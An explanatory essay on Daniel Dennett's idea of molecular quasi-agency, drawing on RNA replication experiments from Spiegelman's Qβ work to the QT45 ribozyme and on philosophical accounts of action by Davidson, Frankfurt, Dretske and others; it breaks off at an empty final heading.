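# Dennett's quasi-agency: whether self-replicating molecules act with nobody home

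## What Dennett said about the first molecules that act

Quasi-agency is purposive activity by something that is unaware of what it does and why. The term comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who applied it to the molecules at the start of life. He held that long before there were cells, there were very large molecules that copied themselves, and that these molecules acted rather than merely having effects on their surroundings. If he was right, something can act without knowing or feeling anything. He set this out in a few paragraphs of *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995) and reworked them for *Kinds of Minds* (1996).

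Dennett worked on the philosophy of mind, science and biology for more than fifty years and spent most of that time teaching at Tufts University. According to *Remembering Daniel C. Dennett, University and Fletcher Professor of Philosophy Emeritus*, Tufts University's announcement of his death at 82, he published 21 books and more than 560 articles.

### Some chemistry and some philosophy

The macromolecules, or very large molecules, that Dennett has in mind are DNA and its chemical relative RNA. According to *Ribonucleic Acid (RNA)*, a glossary entry from the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), RNA is usually a single strand. Its backbone alternates between phosphate and a sugar, and each sugar carries one of four bases: adenine (A), uracil (U), cytosine (C) or guanine (G). All living cells contain RNA, and some viruses carry their genes in it.

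RNA can be copied because its bases pair up, A with U and C with G. A strand can therefore serve as a template on which loose building blocks line up. G-A-C-U collects C-U-G-A opposite it, position by position, and copying that second strand gives G-A-C-U again. Alberts, Johnson and Lewis (2002) point out in *The RNA World and the Origins of Life* that this process is slow and error-prone without catalysts, substances that speed up chemical reactions. Most catalysts in today's cells are proteins called enzymes, but some RNA molecules can catalyse reactions too, so one kind of molecule can both carry a sequence and do chemical work. This is the basis for the hypothesis of an "RNA world", a stage of life's history before DNA and proteins took over most of these functions.

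Natural selection can start with very little. Copying produces errors, so any population of replicating molecules contains variants. Alberts and colleagues note that how a strand folds affects its stability and how well it replicates. Strands that last longer and replicate faster come to fill the mixture without anyone having to choose them.

Agency is the capacity to perform actions, but philosophers define action more or less broadly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* entry begins with a very broad sense, in which anything that brings about a change in something else acts on it. Acid acts on metal in this sense, and agency is virtually everywhere. The usual sense, which Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson made standard, is far narrower. It counts as an action only what a person does intentionally, for a reason, or what the person also does by doing that. For example,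 you turn on the light in order to see, and in doing so you also alert a burglar. Dennett's claim about molecules would be trivial in the broad sense and, by his own account, false in the narrow one, so he has to mean something in between.

Intentionality is the property of being about something, and has no special connection with intentions. In Dennett's example, a belief about Paris and a map of Paris both have it, but Paris itself does not (p. 205). The modern debate goes back to Franz Brentano, who held in 1874 that all mental phenomena have this property and no physical phenomenon does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* entry sums up his thesis as the view that intentionality is the mark of the mental. Dennett thinks aboutness starts in things much simpler than minds. His crudest examples are a lock with its key and a receptor on a brain cell with the endorphin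 molecule that fits it (p. 35).

Consciousness means having experiences, so that there is something it is like to be the thing that has them. Dennett opens *Kinds of Minds* with everyday versions of the puzzle, asking whether a hook through the lip hurts a fish as much as it would hurt you, and whether spiders think or are tiny robots that make webs mindlessly (p. 1). He leaves both questions open at that point, but he never leaves open whether molecules are conscious.

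### The passage in 1995 and in 1996

The earlier version comes in a chapter on biology as a kind of engineering, just after Dennett lays out his general pattern of Darwinian explanation (pp. 200–202). In that pattern, there was once no life, function, reasons or mind, and now there is plenty of each. The change happened in very small steps, with a stretch in the middle where people could argue about whether the thing in question had arrived yet. Dennett refuses to look for the exact point at which it did. He considers whether the first nucleotides, the building blocks of RNA and DNA, had functions or only causal powers, and answers that it makes no difference where we draw the line, because whatever lies just before it will hardly differ from whatever lies just after it.

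Dennett writes that molecular biology lets us witness the birth of agency "in the first macromolecules that have enough complexity to ..." (p. 202). He calls this quasi-agency, as distinct from "florid agency", by which he means full intentional action, where an agent represents reasons, deliberates and consciously decides. He says he finds quasi-agency "alien and vaguely repellent" because there is so much purposeful activity and yet "there's nobody home".

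The inner quotation marks around "do things" are Dennett's. He also puts the phrase in quotation marks forty-odd pages earlier, where he says that a virus is just a huge, complex crystal to a chemist, yet it doesn't just sit there; it reproduces, with variations (p. 156). He calls the first replicators "macros", after the programmer's word for a fragment of code that performs a particular task, because a virus in the usual sense is a parasite on living cells and the first replicators had no cells to live off (pp. 156–157).

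*Kinds of Minds* starts instead with things too simple to have minds, such as a grain of sand, a carbon atom or a water molecule (p. 19). Dennett then says that some much larger molecules can build and shed near-exact copies of themselves if they float in a medium stocked with the right materials. He calls them "natural robots" and denies that they are even alive (p. 20). He then repeats the sentence about the birth of agency with a new ending. In a footnote he acknowledges that he has revised parts of the section from the 1995 book.

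| | 1995 wording | 1996 wording |
|---|---|---|
| What the molecules can do | "do things" (p. 202) | "perform actions, instead of just lying there having effects" (p. 20) |
| What their agency is not | "florid agency" (p. 202) | "fully fledged agency like ours" (p. 20) |
| What could grow from it | "the seeds of intentional action" (p. 202) | "the seeds of our kind of agency" (p. 21) |
| What they fail to grasp | "what they are doing" (p. 202) | what they are doing, and the reasons for it (p. 21) |

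The first row matters most. In it, Dennett writes that molecules perform actions, without scare quotes, and explicitly contrasts this with merely having effects. He is taking up the distinction that philosophers of action care about and putting molecules on the acting side. Since even the wind does things, writing that a molecule "does things", in scare quotes, commits a philosopher to very little.

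In the last row, from 1996, Dennett says outright that "there are reasons for what macromolecules do", and that the molecules are unaware of them (pp. 20–21). In the 1995 paragraph on quasi-agency, he says only that the molecules are "none the wiser". But he already had the idea, because a couple of pages before that paragraph he writes that evolution discovers reasons by "retroactive endorsement" (p. 200), and he gives DNA as a case. Because DNA has two strands, enzymes can repair copying errors in one strand by reference to the other, and this made longer genomes feasible. Nothing was aiming at longer genomes when a second strand first appeared, but once organisms depended on having two strands, there was a reason for the second one. Elsewhere Dennett calls such reasons free-floating rationales.

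In the 1995 discussion, straight after introducing quasi-agency, Dennett argues that doing something always carries the risk of doing it wrong (p. 203). He suggests that the first error ever made was a copying error, and that it counts as an error only because the line of copies dies out or becomes less able to replicate. Before that, nothing that happened went right or wrong. The parallel pages of *Kinds of Minds* (1996) omit this argument, but a version of it appears later in the book, when Dennett discusses organisms that have to tell food from everything else (p. 37). He doesn't define action by the possibility of error in either book, but that possibility is a fair candidate for something that an action has and a mere effect lacks.

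### Eigen's virus

In both versions, Dennett relies on the same long quotation from Manfred Eigen's *Steps Towards Life* (1992, p. 40). The quotation describes an RNA phage, a virus that infects bacteria and carries its genes as RNA. Physics Today's *Manfred Eigen* recounts that Eigen shared the 1967 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for measuring ultrafast reactions and turned to molecular evolution in the 1970s.

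Eigen treats the virus as if it had a series of problems to solve. It needs a material in which to pack and protect its genetic information, and a way to get that information into a host cell. Once inside, it needs a mechanism that copies its own RNA and not the cell's, which is far more abundant. It must also "arrange for" its information to proliferate, which usually destroys the cell. The cell does nearly all the copying work, and the virus contributes a single protein factor, specially adapted to viral RNA. The resulting enzyme stays inactive until a "password" on the viral RNA "is shown". When the enzyme "sees" the password, it copies that RNA very efficiently and ignores the host's. Viral RNA soon floods the cell, which also produces large amounts of coat protein. The protein encloses the RNA, and the cell bursts and releases the new virus particles. Eigen adds that this whole programme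 runs automatically.

A chemist could describe the process without mentioning a password. The enzyme binds to a particular feature of one kind of RNA, binds poorly or not at all to other kinds, and copies what it binds. In 1996 Dennett conceded that Eigen's words "arrange for", "sees" and "ignores" are "poetic license, to be sure", with their meanings stretched for the occasion (p. 22). But he finds it an "irresistible stretch" because the agency words draw attention to the most striking thing about these molecules, which is that they are systematic. Their control systems respond appropriately to variation in their circumstances. One can even "fool" them, he says, but only with novelties that their ancestors did not regularly meet. That last remark has some content beyond the metaphor, since an experimenter could use it to decide where to look for failures.

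Nobody has ever observed the earliest replicators, so Dennett uses the phage in their place, introducing it in 1996 as a modern descendant of them (p. 21). The phage is a rather remote substitute, because it can't replicate without a living cell, which the first replicators by definition lacked. And although Dennett describes a virus as "a single huge molecule" (p. 19), Eigen's virus has a protein coat around its RNA and also depends on an enzyme.

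Dennett also writes that our molecular ancestors were agentlike in some ways but "undeniably passive" in others (p. 24). They floated at random and went wherever their surroundings pushed them. Like cocked guns or an open steel trap, he says, they were ready to go off but had no hope, resolve or attention. The first cells had acquired machinery for extracting energy and repairing themselves, but they were no better at steering themselves (pp. 24–25).

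A little later Dennett says that the simple chemical switches inside such early organisms have results that are "like intentional actions" in that they are "effects produced by information-modulated, goal-seeking systems" (p. 26). This is about as close as the chapter comes to stating what makes an effect an action, and he still says only "like". On the same page he calls thermostats "simple pseudoagents" and describes the intentional stance, his name for predicting a thing's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent, as the perspective that makes agenthood visible, whether "pseudo or genuine". A reader who took page 20 literally would conclude that molecules act, but one who started from page 26 might conclude only that it is useful to describe them that way.

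### Five claims

There are at least five claims in these few pages.

1. **Some molecules perform actions.** Self-replicating macromolecules of sufficient complexity do more than have effects (*Kinds of Minds*, p. 20; in the weaker wording, *Darwin's Dangerous Idea*, p. 202).
2. **There are reasons for what they do** (*Kinds of Minds*, p. 21).
3. **The molecules are unaware of those reasons** (*Kinds of Minds*, p. 21).
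4. **Their sort of agency is the only possible ground from which ours could grow** (*Darwin's Dangerous Idea*, p. 202; *Kinds of Minds*, p. 21).
5. **We descend from such molecules and consist of them** (*Darwin's Dangerous Idea*, p. 206; *Kinds of Minds*, pp. 22–24).

Dennett spends the most space arguing that we descend from robots and are made of them. He says that all living things belong to one family tree, and that the human branch leads back through fish, worm-like sea creatures and single cells to self-replicating macromolecules. He writes, "Your great-great-... grandmother was a robot!" The body, he adds, is also a collection of molecular machines, from hemoglobin and antibodies on up. He concludes that something made entirely of robots can exhibit consciousness, "because you do if anything does" (p. 24). He does not conclude that people are robots, since we also descend from fish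 and are not fish. He considers two alternatives, dualism, on which minds consist of some nonphysical stuff, and vitalism, on which living things contain a special extra ingredient, and regards both as discredited.

The claim about ancestry doesn't establish that any molecule has ever acted. A biologist can accept that she descends from replicating RNA and still hold that agency first appeared with cells, with animals that have nervous systems, or with people.

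The claim about the "only possible ground" might mean that agency like ours could never arise anywhere except from molecular quasi-agency, or only that it did arise that way on Earth. The word "possible" suggests the stronger reading, but a page earlier Dennett calls DNA and RNA a precondition for all minds, "at least, all minds on this planet" (p. 20). The two readings have different implications for anything, such as a machine, that doesn't owe its existence to replicating molecules in the way an organism does.

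The word "unaware" is also ambiguous, because a creature can have a mind and still be unaware of the reasons for what it does. Dennett makes this point about instincts. Many dog mothers won't mate with their sons, and we have no grounds for thinking that dogs understand why, but people also feel strong aversions without any idea of the reason for them (p. 10). When Dennett writes that nobody is home in the molecule, he is making the stronger claim that there is no one there who could know the reasons.

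## What self-replicating molecules do in the laboratory

Dennett's earliest agents are molecules that, when surrounded by the right materials, build and shed copies of themselves. Biochemists have replicated RNA in test tubes since the 1960s, but in most of these experiments something other than the RNA did the copying. A few RNA molecules can copy RNA, but they shed the copies only with great difficulty.

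### How the virus Qβ multiplies

Eigen's phage, which needs only one protein factor of its own, closely resembles Qβ, a virus that infects the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*. The Qβ genome is a single strand of RNA about 4,200 nucleotides long. The National Library of Medicine's *RNA Replicase and Spiegelman's "Little Monster," 1961-1969* quotes the biologist Sol Spiegelman's estimate that the cell already contains some 10,000 free RNA molecules when this strand arrives. An enzyme that copied any RNA it encountered would almost never copy the virus's, so Spiegelman reasoned that there had to be a more selective enzyme. His group found one for a phage called MS2 and then another for Qβ, which copied only Qβ RNA.

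A replicase is an enzyme that copies RNA from an RNA template. The replicase of the virus Qβ consists of four proteins (Tomita, 2014, *Structures and Functions of Qβ Replicase*). The viral RNA encodes only one of them, the β-subunit, which links nucleotides into a chain. The other three, EF-Tu, EF-Ts and S1, come from the host bacterium, which needs them to make its own proteins. Going by the weights listed in *Function of the RNA Coliphage Qβ Proteins in Medical In Vitro Evolution*, the viral protein makes up only about 30 per cent of the complex by weight.

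The copying goes roughly like this:

1. The cell's ribosomes, which make proteins by reading RNA, read the viral strand and produce the β-subunit. It binds to the three bacterial proteins.
2. S1 grips a stretch in the interior of the viral RNA, the M-site, about 1,400 nucleotides from the end where copying starts. Because of the way the RNA folds, this brings that end close to the β-subunit's active site.
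3. The end has the sequence C-C-A. The enzyme skips the final A, which stacks against the first new base pair and steadies it, and begins by pairing a G with the neighbouring C.
4. The β-subunit adds nucleotides one at a time. For the first nine or ten, the new strand stays paired with the template. Then part of the β-subunit acts as a wedge between them, and the template slides out through a tunnel between the β-subunit and EF-Tu.
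5. At the far end, the enzyme adds one more A, which has no counterpart in the template. The protein and the paired RNA form a pocket there that fits the building block for A better than the others.
6. The finished strand is the complement of the viral RNA, or minus strand. It too ends in C-C-A, so the enzyme can copy it in turn, which yields new viral RNA, or plus strand. S1 is dispensable for this half of the cycle.

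Eigen's "password" is therefore how well a strand fits the enzyme, and strands can fit better or worse. RNA that lacks the final A, or ends in C-C-U or C-C-G, is a poorer template. Tomita also reports that the better S1 binds RNA, the more efficiently copying starts. Kutlubaeva, Chetverina and Chetverin (2017) report in *The Contribution of Ribosomal Protein S1 to the Structure and Function of Qβ Replicase* that S1 can also displace RNA from the complex. Biochemists had long supposed that it only held the template in place.

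Most of the complex that copies Qβ thus comes from another organism, which makes the virus even less like Dennett's "single huge molecule". If anything here does the copying, it is more plausibly the replicase than the RNA.

### Seventy-four transfers

Purified replicase also works outside a cell. In 1965 Spiegelman's group let it copy Qβ RNA in a test tube, used a little of the product to start a second tube, and repeated this fifteen times. The RNA in the last tube, nearly all of it made in the laboratory, still infected bacteria. Newspapers wrote about life in a test tube, but Spiegelman pointed out that he had started with a piece of something living and made more of it.

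Two years later Mills, Peterson and Spiegelman (1967), in *An Extracellular Darwinian Experiment with a Self-Duplicating Nucleic Acid Molecule*, turned the procedure into a test of natural selection. They wanted to know what would happen to RNA molecules if "the only demand made on them is the Biblical injunction, multiply", as fast as possible. Each tube held a quarter of a millilitre of solution with replicase and loose nucleotides. They added Qβ RNA to the first tube, kept it at 35°C for 20 minutes, moved 0.02 ml of the mixture to a fresh tube, and repeated the process. After the first 13 reactions they shortened the time in stages to 15, 10, 7 and finally 5 minutes, which they used from the 53rd transfer on. A strand that took too long to finish had little chance of reaching the next tube.

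The RNA lost the ability to infect bacteria after the fourth transfer. By the ninth, no RNA of the original size was left. By the 74th, the replicating molecule had lost 83 per cent of the genome, and it replicated 15 times as fast as the full viral RNA.

The figure of 15 is the product of two factors. With the shortened RNA as template, the replicase linked nucleotides 2.6 times as fast, and each copy needed only 17 per cent as many of them (2.6 ÷ 0.17 ≈ 15). Shortening alone would have made copying about six times as fast, and Mills and colleagues inferred that the variant also interacted more efficiently with the replicase. The share of G among its nucleotides had also risen, from about 23 to 29 per cent. The variant was not a random fragment of the genome, because random fragments of Qβ RNA can't complete a round of copying.

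This is Darwinian evolution by any ordinary standard, since the strands varied, passed on their variations and multiplied at different rates. But the RNA did not catalyze its own copying. Nothing in the tubes could translate a gene into protein, so the experimenters had to add the replicase each time. *Constructive Approaches for Understanding the Origin of Self-Replication and Evolution* notes that researchers also supplied the polymerases, the enzymes that string nucleotides together, in several later systems called "self-replicating".

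Mills and colleagues called the RNA "self-duplicating" for the more limited reason that the template supplies the sequence. Spiegelman's laboratory had given the same enzyme preparation two genetically distinct Qβ RNAs, and each time the product matched the RNA that went in. The RNA supplies the sequence much as a page in a photocopier supplies the text, although RNA copies, unlike photocopies, compete for what copies them.

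The shortened RNA also lends some support to Dennett's remark that one can "fool" a molecular control system with novelties. In a cell, the features that the replicase binds to normally come attached to a whole viral genome. The shortened RNA has these features and little else. It binds the replicase very tightly but can no longer direct the making of virus particles. Mills and colleagues suggested that such strands might interfere with an infection by tying up the enzyme.

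### Taking the protein away

RNA molecules that catalyse reactions are called ribozymes, and a ribozyme could in principle copy RNA without a protein. In 2009, Tracey Lincoln and Gerald Joyce described a protein-free system in "Self-sustained replication of an RNA enzyme". It uses two ribozymes, each about 70 nucleotides long according to Chemistry World's *An evolving, self-replicating RNA system adds weight to 'RNA World' theory*. Each ribozyme makes the other by joining two ready-made pieces. Joyce reports in *Self-sustained Evolution of RNA* that the ribozymes multiply 100-fold in five hours at 42°C and continue as long as someone transfers them to fresh supplies. The researchers also started a mixture from 12 variant pairs. Ribozymes occasionally joined mismatched pieces, and within 100 hours three of the resulting recombinants made up a third of the population.

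Each ribozyme forms only one bond, between two pieces that the experimenters had already assembled. Joyce acknowledges that the system can't produce a new function, because its heritable variation lies in two regions of seven or eight nucleotides each, with 144 possible combinations in the 12-pair experiment. Polymerase ribozymes build from small units and can make a change at any position, which is why *RNA Synthesis by in Vitro Selected Ribozymes for Recreating an RNA World* rates them above joining enzymes for open-ended evolution.

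Joyce's group later modified these ribozymes to multiply only when the drug theophylline is present. Part of the RNA folds into its working shape only around the drug, and the growth rate depends on how much of the drug there is. So even a 70-nucleotide molecule can show a little of the responsiveness that struck Dennett in Eigen's phage, although here people chose the trigger and designed the response.

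Papastavrou, Horning and Joyce (2024), in *RNA-catalyzed evolution of catalytic RNA*, used a true polymerase ribozyme, which adds single nucleotides, to copy the hammerhead, a small ribozyme that cuts RNA. They kept only the copies that could still cut, and ran eight rounds with each of two versions of the polymerase. The older version copied 81.4 per cent of nucleotides correctly over a full cycle of copying both strands, and its hammerheads drifted into random sequences with almost no activity. The newer version copied 89.1 per cent correctly. Its hammerheads kept working and gave rise to variants that were somewhat worse at cutting but fitter overall because they were easier to copy.

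Eigen's theory of the error threshold predicts such a sharp difference. The advantage of the best sequence has to outweigh the chance of miscopying it, and that chance rises with length. As a first approximation, the highest tolerable error rate is one divided by the number of nucleotides that have to be right, or 3.7 per cent for the 27 copied positions of the hammerhead. The newer polymerase makes errors at nearly three times that rate and still succeeds. Papastavrou and colleagues attribute this to strong selection and to the many positions where a mistake does little harm. They estimate that the polymerase itself, which has 182 nucleotides, would need a fidelity of 97 to 98 per cent to sustain its own evolution, and it has never copied itself. They also used protein enzymes to multiply the RNA between rounds, though a control showed that this step didn't favour particular sequences.

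### QT45

The polymerase ribozymes of Joyce's lineage are 150 to 300 nucleotides long and fold into stable shapes. Large, tightly folded strands are hard to copy and unlikely to have formed by chance, yet biochemists took it for granted that an RNA had to be large and elaborate to copy other RNA.

In *A small polymerase ribozyme that can synthesize itself and its complementary strand*, Gianni, Kwok and colleagues (2026) searched for a smaller polymerase ribozyme. They began with about ten trillion short RNA strands, each with a random stretch of 20, 30 or 40 nucleotides. Each strand carried a piece of RNA on a flexible tether, and the researchers tested whether the strand could join this piece to a separate starter strand, or primer, that had a chemical tag. Strands that succeeded became attached to the tag, so the researchers could pull them out, copy them and repeat the test. In later rounds,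 the strands also had to add triplets, blocks of three linked nucleotides, in the order set by a template.

After 11 rounds of selection, the researchers had three unrelated ribozymes. They introduced random mutations, ran seven more rounds, and trimmed the best ribozyme to 45 nucleotides. They named it QT45, for "Quite Tiny". It works in ice at −7°C, where the RNA and salts become concentrated in the liquid that remains between the crystals. It can copy many different templates, including the hammerhead ribozyme's.

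Like Qβ, a ribozyme needs two reactions to reproduce its sequence. One makes the complementary minus strand from the ribozyme, and the other makes a new ribozyme from the minus strand. QT45 can carry out both, but faces an obstacle in each.

QT45 has to be folded to catalyse the synthesis of its minus strand and unfolded to serve as the template, so one molecule can't do both at once. In a solution of many molecules, some are folded at any moment, and these can copy the unfolded ones. Triplets bind to unfolded strands and hold them open, so too many triplets leave too few working ribozymes. At a suitable triplet concentration, with all 64 possible triplets present, the yield of full-length minus strand was 0.24 per cent after 72 days. On average, each nucleotide was correct 94.1 per cent of the time, and 10.9 per cent of the full-length strands contained no errors.

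The minus strand is the template for making the ribozyme QT45, but QT45 sticks to it. The two strands are complementary along their whole length, so they pair up into an inert double strand. Adding more QT45 made the problem worse, and the reaction stalled before any copy was complete. To find out why, Gianni and colleagues tested 5TU, an unrelated polymerase ribozyme. 5TU copied the minus strand efficiently without QT45 but stalled when QT45 was present, so QT45 was evidently blocking the template regardless of which ribozyme did the copying.

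The researchers got round this by using a ready-made piece of six nucleotides, which binds the template more firmly than a triplet does. They had tried such pieces at several positions, and only those that matched one loop of the ribozyme worked. With one of these pieces and the triplets needed for the rest of the sequence, the yield was 0.17 per cent after 72 days. They supplied no other triplets, so the result doesn't test how well QT45 would pick out the right ones from all 64.

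These yields are tiny. Under the group's standard conditions, half of the QT45 breaks down in about 117 days, so roughly a third would be gone after 72 days, far more than the reactions make. Accuracy is also a problem. Using a model based on measured mutants, Gianni and colleagues found that less than 0.5 per cent of an evolving population would be working ribozymes at QT45's present fidelity. At 97.4 per cent fidelity, which another ribozyme has reached, the share would be about 12 per cent.

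### Why the two halves don't yet make a cycle

Gianni and colleagues ran the two reactions separately. To make a cycle, the product of each would have to become the template for the other in the same mixture, where plus and minus strands would keep pairing up. Qβ replicase wedges its strands apart as it copies. Ribozymes rely on outside conditions to separate the strands, and those conditions also tend to destroy RNA. Attwater, Augustin and colleagues found that a double strand of just 30 nucleotides needs more than 90°C to come apart (*Trinucleotide substrates under pH–freeze–thaw cycles enable open-ended exponential RNA replication*, 2025). Separated strands pair up again within seconds or minutes, while a ribozyme takes hours or days to copy one.

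Their partial solution also uses triplets. They separated the strands with acid and heat, neutralised the solution and froze it. Triplets coated the separated strands before they could pair up again, and the ribozyme then linked the triplets together. After four cycles, each starting double strand had yielded about two new copies of one strand and one of the other. The ribozyme was a relative of 5TU, and it copied short RNAs, including a fragment of itself. Gianni and colleagues showed that QT45 can copy both strands of a model RNA under the same treatment, but they didn't do this with QT45's own sequence.

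*Bridging the gap from chemistry to life*, from the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology, where the work took place, describes QT45 as "a tiny RNA that can copy itself" and explains further down that this happened in two separate reactions. Higgs (2026), in *How Strong Is the Case for the RNA World?*, regards QT45 as a demonstration that ribozymes can self-replicate. That is true of each half of the process, but no QT45 molecule has yet been copied through both halves without an experimenter intervening between them. Higgs also observes that a single polymerase could never copy itself, because it needs other polymerases and complementary strands. Dennett's phrase "copies of themselves" therefore has to mean that molecules of one kind copy other molecules of that kind.

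A working cycle would also produce useless strands through copying errors. The polymerases would spend time copying these strands, which don't help copy others. Higgs calls them parasites, a term that also fits the shortened Qβ RNA. In a well-stirred solution, the parasites eventually displace the polymerases. In his models, the polymerases persist if they stay near other polymerases on a surface or inside small compartments, as long as errors aren't too frequent.

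Two preprints from August 2026 describe the larger ribozymes that add single nucleotides. In *Cryo-EM of a nucleotide-polymerizing ribozyme enables its predictive improvement*, Szokoli, Hingey and colleagues determined the structure of one and found its front end stuck to another part of the molecule. Freeing that end, with matching changes to the template, made the ribozyme about one and a half times as fast. They state that no ribozyme can yet copy itself from single nucleotides. In *Structure of an RNA polymerase ribozyme replication complex*, Strutzenberg, Horning and colleagues determined the structure of a polymerase ribozyme holding a template, a primer and an incoming building block. Its parts have much the same "right hand" arrangement as those of protein polymerases, including Qβ's β-subunit. Both results should help in designing better ribozymes, but neither completes the replication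 cycle.

### Five test cases

Dennett remarked that a virus doesn't just sit there, and the same is true of an ordinary crystal. A crystal grows in a strong enough salt solution, and each new layer repeats the arrangement of the layer below. Anyone who credits molecules with actions has to decide whether the crystal's growth is an action too. A bacterium such as *E. coli* does much more than a crystal, because it makes its own copying machinery.

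Evolving and doing chemical work are separable. The shortened Qβ RNA evolved over 74 transfers without catalysing anything. QT45 catalyses the copying of its own sequence, but its 18 rounds of evolution depended on people selecting the strands they wanted.

| Case | What multiplies or grows | What does the work | What has to come from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| A growing salt crystal | A regular arrangement, with no sequence to pass on | Attraction between the particles | Dissolved salt |
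| The shortened Qβ RNA | 17 per cent of a viral genome | Qβ replicase | The replicase, nucleotides and regular transfers to new tubes |
| The whole Qβ virus | RNA in a protein coat | One viral protein together with the host's proteins and ribosomes | A living bacterium |
| QT45 | A sequence of 45 nucleotides, so far in two separate reactions | Other QT45 molecules | Triplets, one piece of six nucleotides, ice, and a way to part the strands |
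| A bacterium | A whole cell, with its DNA | Its own enzymes and ribosomes | Nutrients and a tolerable environment |

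## The difference between having an effect and performing an action

Dennett held that macromolecules, such as an enzyme that copies RNA, perform actions instead of just having effects, but he never said exactly what an action is. Philosophers have proposed definitions ranging from one that counts acid dissolving zinc as an action to one that excludes even a bacterium swimming towards sugar.

### Dennett's marks of action

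Dennett comes nearest to a definition in his 1996 comments on Eigen's virus (p. 22) and his 1995 remark about the risk of doing something wrong. Together they give four marks of action:

- Systematic control: the thing's effects come from a control system that does its job efficiently.
- Sensitivity to variation: it responds differently in different circumstances, and appropriately.
- Openness to deception: something can fool it, but only something that its ancestors didn't regularly meet.
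- The possibility of error: what it does can go wrong.

He also calls the molecules "opportunistic, ingenious, devious", but it is hard to see how anyone could test a molecule for deviousness.

Even a salt crystal is sensitive to variation, since it grows in a strong solution and dissolves in a weak one. But it has no right way to respond, and responding "appropriately" presupposes a standard that a response can meet or miss. Deception needs a standard as well. When a foreign ion of about the right size and charge slips into a growing crystal, we have little reason to say the ion fooled the crystal, because nothing ever depended on keeping it out. When the shortened Qβ RNA ties up a replicase, however, something did depend on the enzyme's selectivity, because the virus would hardly multiply without it.

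A great deal therefore rests on whether a molecule can get anything wrong.

### The first mistake

Dennett's slogan is "No taking without mistaking". He needs an account of mistakes that doesn't bring in anyone who could recognise one, and he finds it in copying. He thinks a miscopying is an error because it harms the line of copies, and he insists that this harm is objective and exists whether or not anyone looks or cares (p. 203).

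Dennett adds that no sequence is intrinsically the correct one, and that most mutations are what engineers call "don't-cares", because they make no discernible difference to survival. Selection gradually gathers the better versions into clusters. The centre of a cluster is the wild type, and a copy is a mistake only relative to that wild type (p. 204). The same copy might be a great improvement relative to an emerging wild type.

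The deletions that shortened the Qβ RNA would be fatal errors for a virus that lives in gut bacteria. They were improvements in Spiegelman's test tubes only because the experimenters kept selecting for fast replication.

This is a respectable account of how there can be right and wrong without a judge, but it doesn't yet show that molecules act. Dennett argues that doing something brings a risk of doing it wrong. He would need the converse, that whatever can go wrong is acting. A heart can beat irregularly and a clock can run slow, yet few people would conclude that they perform actions.

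It is also unclear who makes the mistake. In Spiegelman's tubes, the replicase inserted the wrong nucleotide, and the error harmed the RNA's line. The enzyme's prospects didn't change, because the experimenters supplied fresh replicase whatever happened. By contrast, when someone misreads a sign, the same person does the reading and falls short of what they wanted from it. Donald Davidson pointed out in his 1971 essay "Agency" that, strictly speaking, nobody can misread a sign intentionally. Misreading is still something we do, because it is a failed attempt to read correctly.

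QT45 is somewhat more like the reader than the replicase is. A QT45 molecule that copies badly harms the prospects of its own kind but is not harmed itself, whereas a bacterium that swims into poison is harmed by its own mistake.

### Acid, coffee and a battleship

Alvarez and Hyman (1998), in *Agents and their Actions*, defend the broad sense of agency, in which acid literally acts on metal. They define an action as an agent's causing of an event.

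They deny that agents cause their own actions. If an action were an event that you caused, then causing it would presumably be another action, which you would also have to cause, and so on without end. An agent instead causes the result of the action. When acid dissolves zinc, the result is the zinc's dissolving, and the action is the acid's bringing this about.

The philosopher Richard Taylor had objected that inanimate things are passive, since it never makes sense to say that it is up to the acid whether it dissolves a lump of zinc. Alvarez and Hyman reply that this shows only that the acid can't choose whether to use its power. It still has the power and uses it. They add that nothing, except possibly God, is simply active or simply passive. A boxer, for example, is active in landing a punch and passive in taking one. In their view, the acid and the man who drops the zinc into it are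 both genuine agents, though only the man can choose, and choose for a reason.

If they are right, Dennett's molecules act, but so does the acid. Agency would then be older than any replicator and could not have begun with macromolecules. His contrast between performing actions and having effects would also fail, because a thing that has effects by exercising its own powers is already acting.

Davidson's essay goes to the other extreme. He describes a morning on which he wakes, shaves, goes downstairs, stumbles on a rug and spills his coffee. He did some of these things, and others happened to him. For Davidson, whether a person performed an action depends on whether what they did was intentional under some true description. If you empty your cup on purpose, believing it holds tea, then spilling the coffee is your action, even though you didn't mean to spill coffee. If you spill it because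 someone jiggles your hand, it isn't. By the same test, an officer who torpedoes the *Bismarck*, believing it is the *Tirpitz*, has performed the action of sinking the *Bismarck*.

No description makes the copying of RNA intentional, since molecules have no intentions. They don't act in Davidson's sense, and presumably neither do bacteria. But this doesn't refute Dennett, who introduced quasi-agency as something less than intentional action. Davidson framed his test for persons, and even there he found it disappointing to explain agency through intention, which he thought was more obscure. Elisabeth Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, argues that philosophers who start from intentional action find it hard to give any positive account of more elementary kinds. We may learn nothing about bacteria from Davidson's theory except that they don't act intentionally.

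### Spiders and rats

In "The Problem of Action" (1978), Harry Frankfurt set out to explain the contrast between what an agent does and what merely happens to him, and he wanted his account to cover simpler creatures too. The lecture slides *Frankfurt's Argument from Spiders* quote him as holding that this contrast is the same in spiders as in people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a spider walking across a table directly controls its legs, and their movements have a purpose for the spider. If a boy tied strings to the legs and pulled, they might move in just the same way, but the spider wouldn't be walking.

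The example is awkward for Davidson. If the contrast is the same in humans and spiders, and spiders have no intentions, then intention can't be what makes the difference in humans. *Mind and Reality*, another set of lecture notes, questions whether we can be sure that spiders have no intentions and points to research on spider cognition. Perhaps Frankfurt should have chosen a less intelligent animal, but his argument would have the same form.

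Frankfurt himself explains the difference in terms of guidance. A movement is purposive when some mechanism would correct it if other forces pushed it off course. It is an action when the creature itself does the guiding, and not merely a mechanism inside it. When the light fades, your pupils widen for a purpose, but you don't widen them. Guidance doesn't require constant effort. A driver coasting downhill can be in charge of the car without touching anything for a while, because she would step in if it strayed.

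Fred Dretske's *Explaining Behavior* (1988) sets a weaker requirement, defining behaviour as a process in which something inside a system causes a movement. When a rat lifts its paw, the cause is inside the rat. If you lift the paw for it, the movement is the same, but the rat hasn't done anything. The internal cause needn't be a thought or a choice, so reflexes count as behaviour, and plants behave too.

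For Dretske, intentional action is behaviour that the animal's reasons help to explain. A thing could therefore behave without doing anything for a reason of its own. Such behaviour may be the closest match to Dennett's phrase about molecules that do more than lie there. The comparison works only if we can tell what is inside a system from what is outside it, which is easy with a rat but harder with a molecule in solution.

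### Staying in existence

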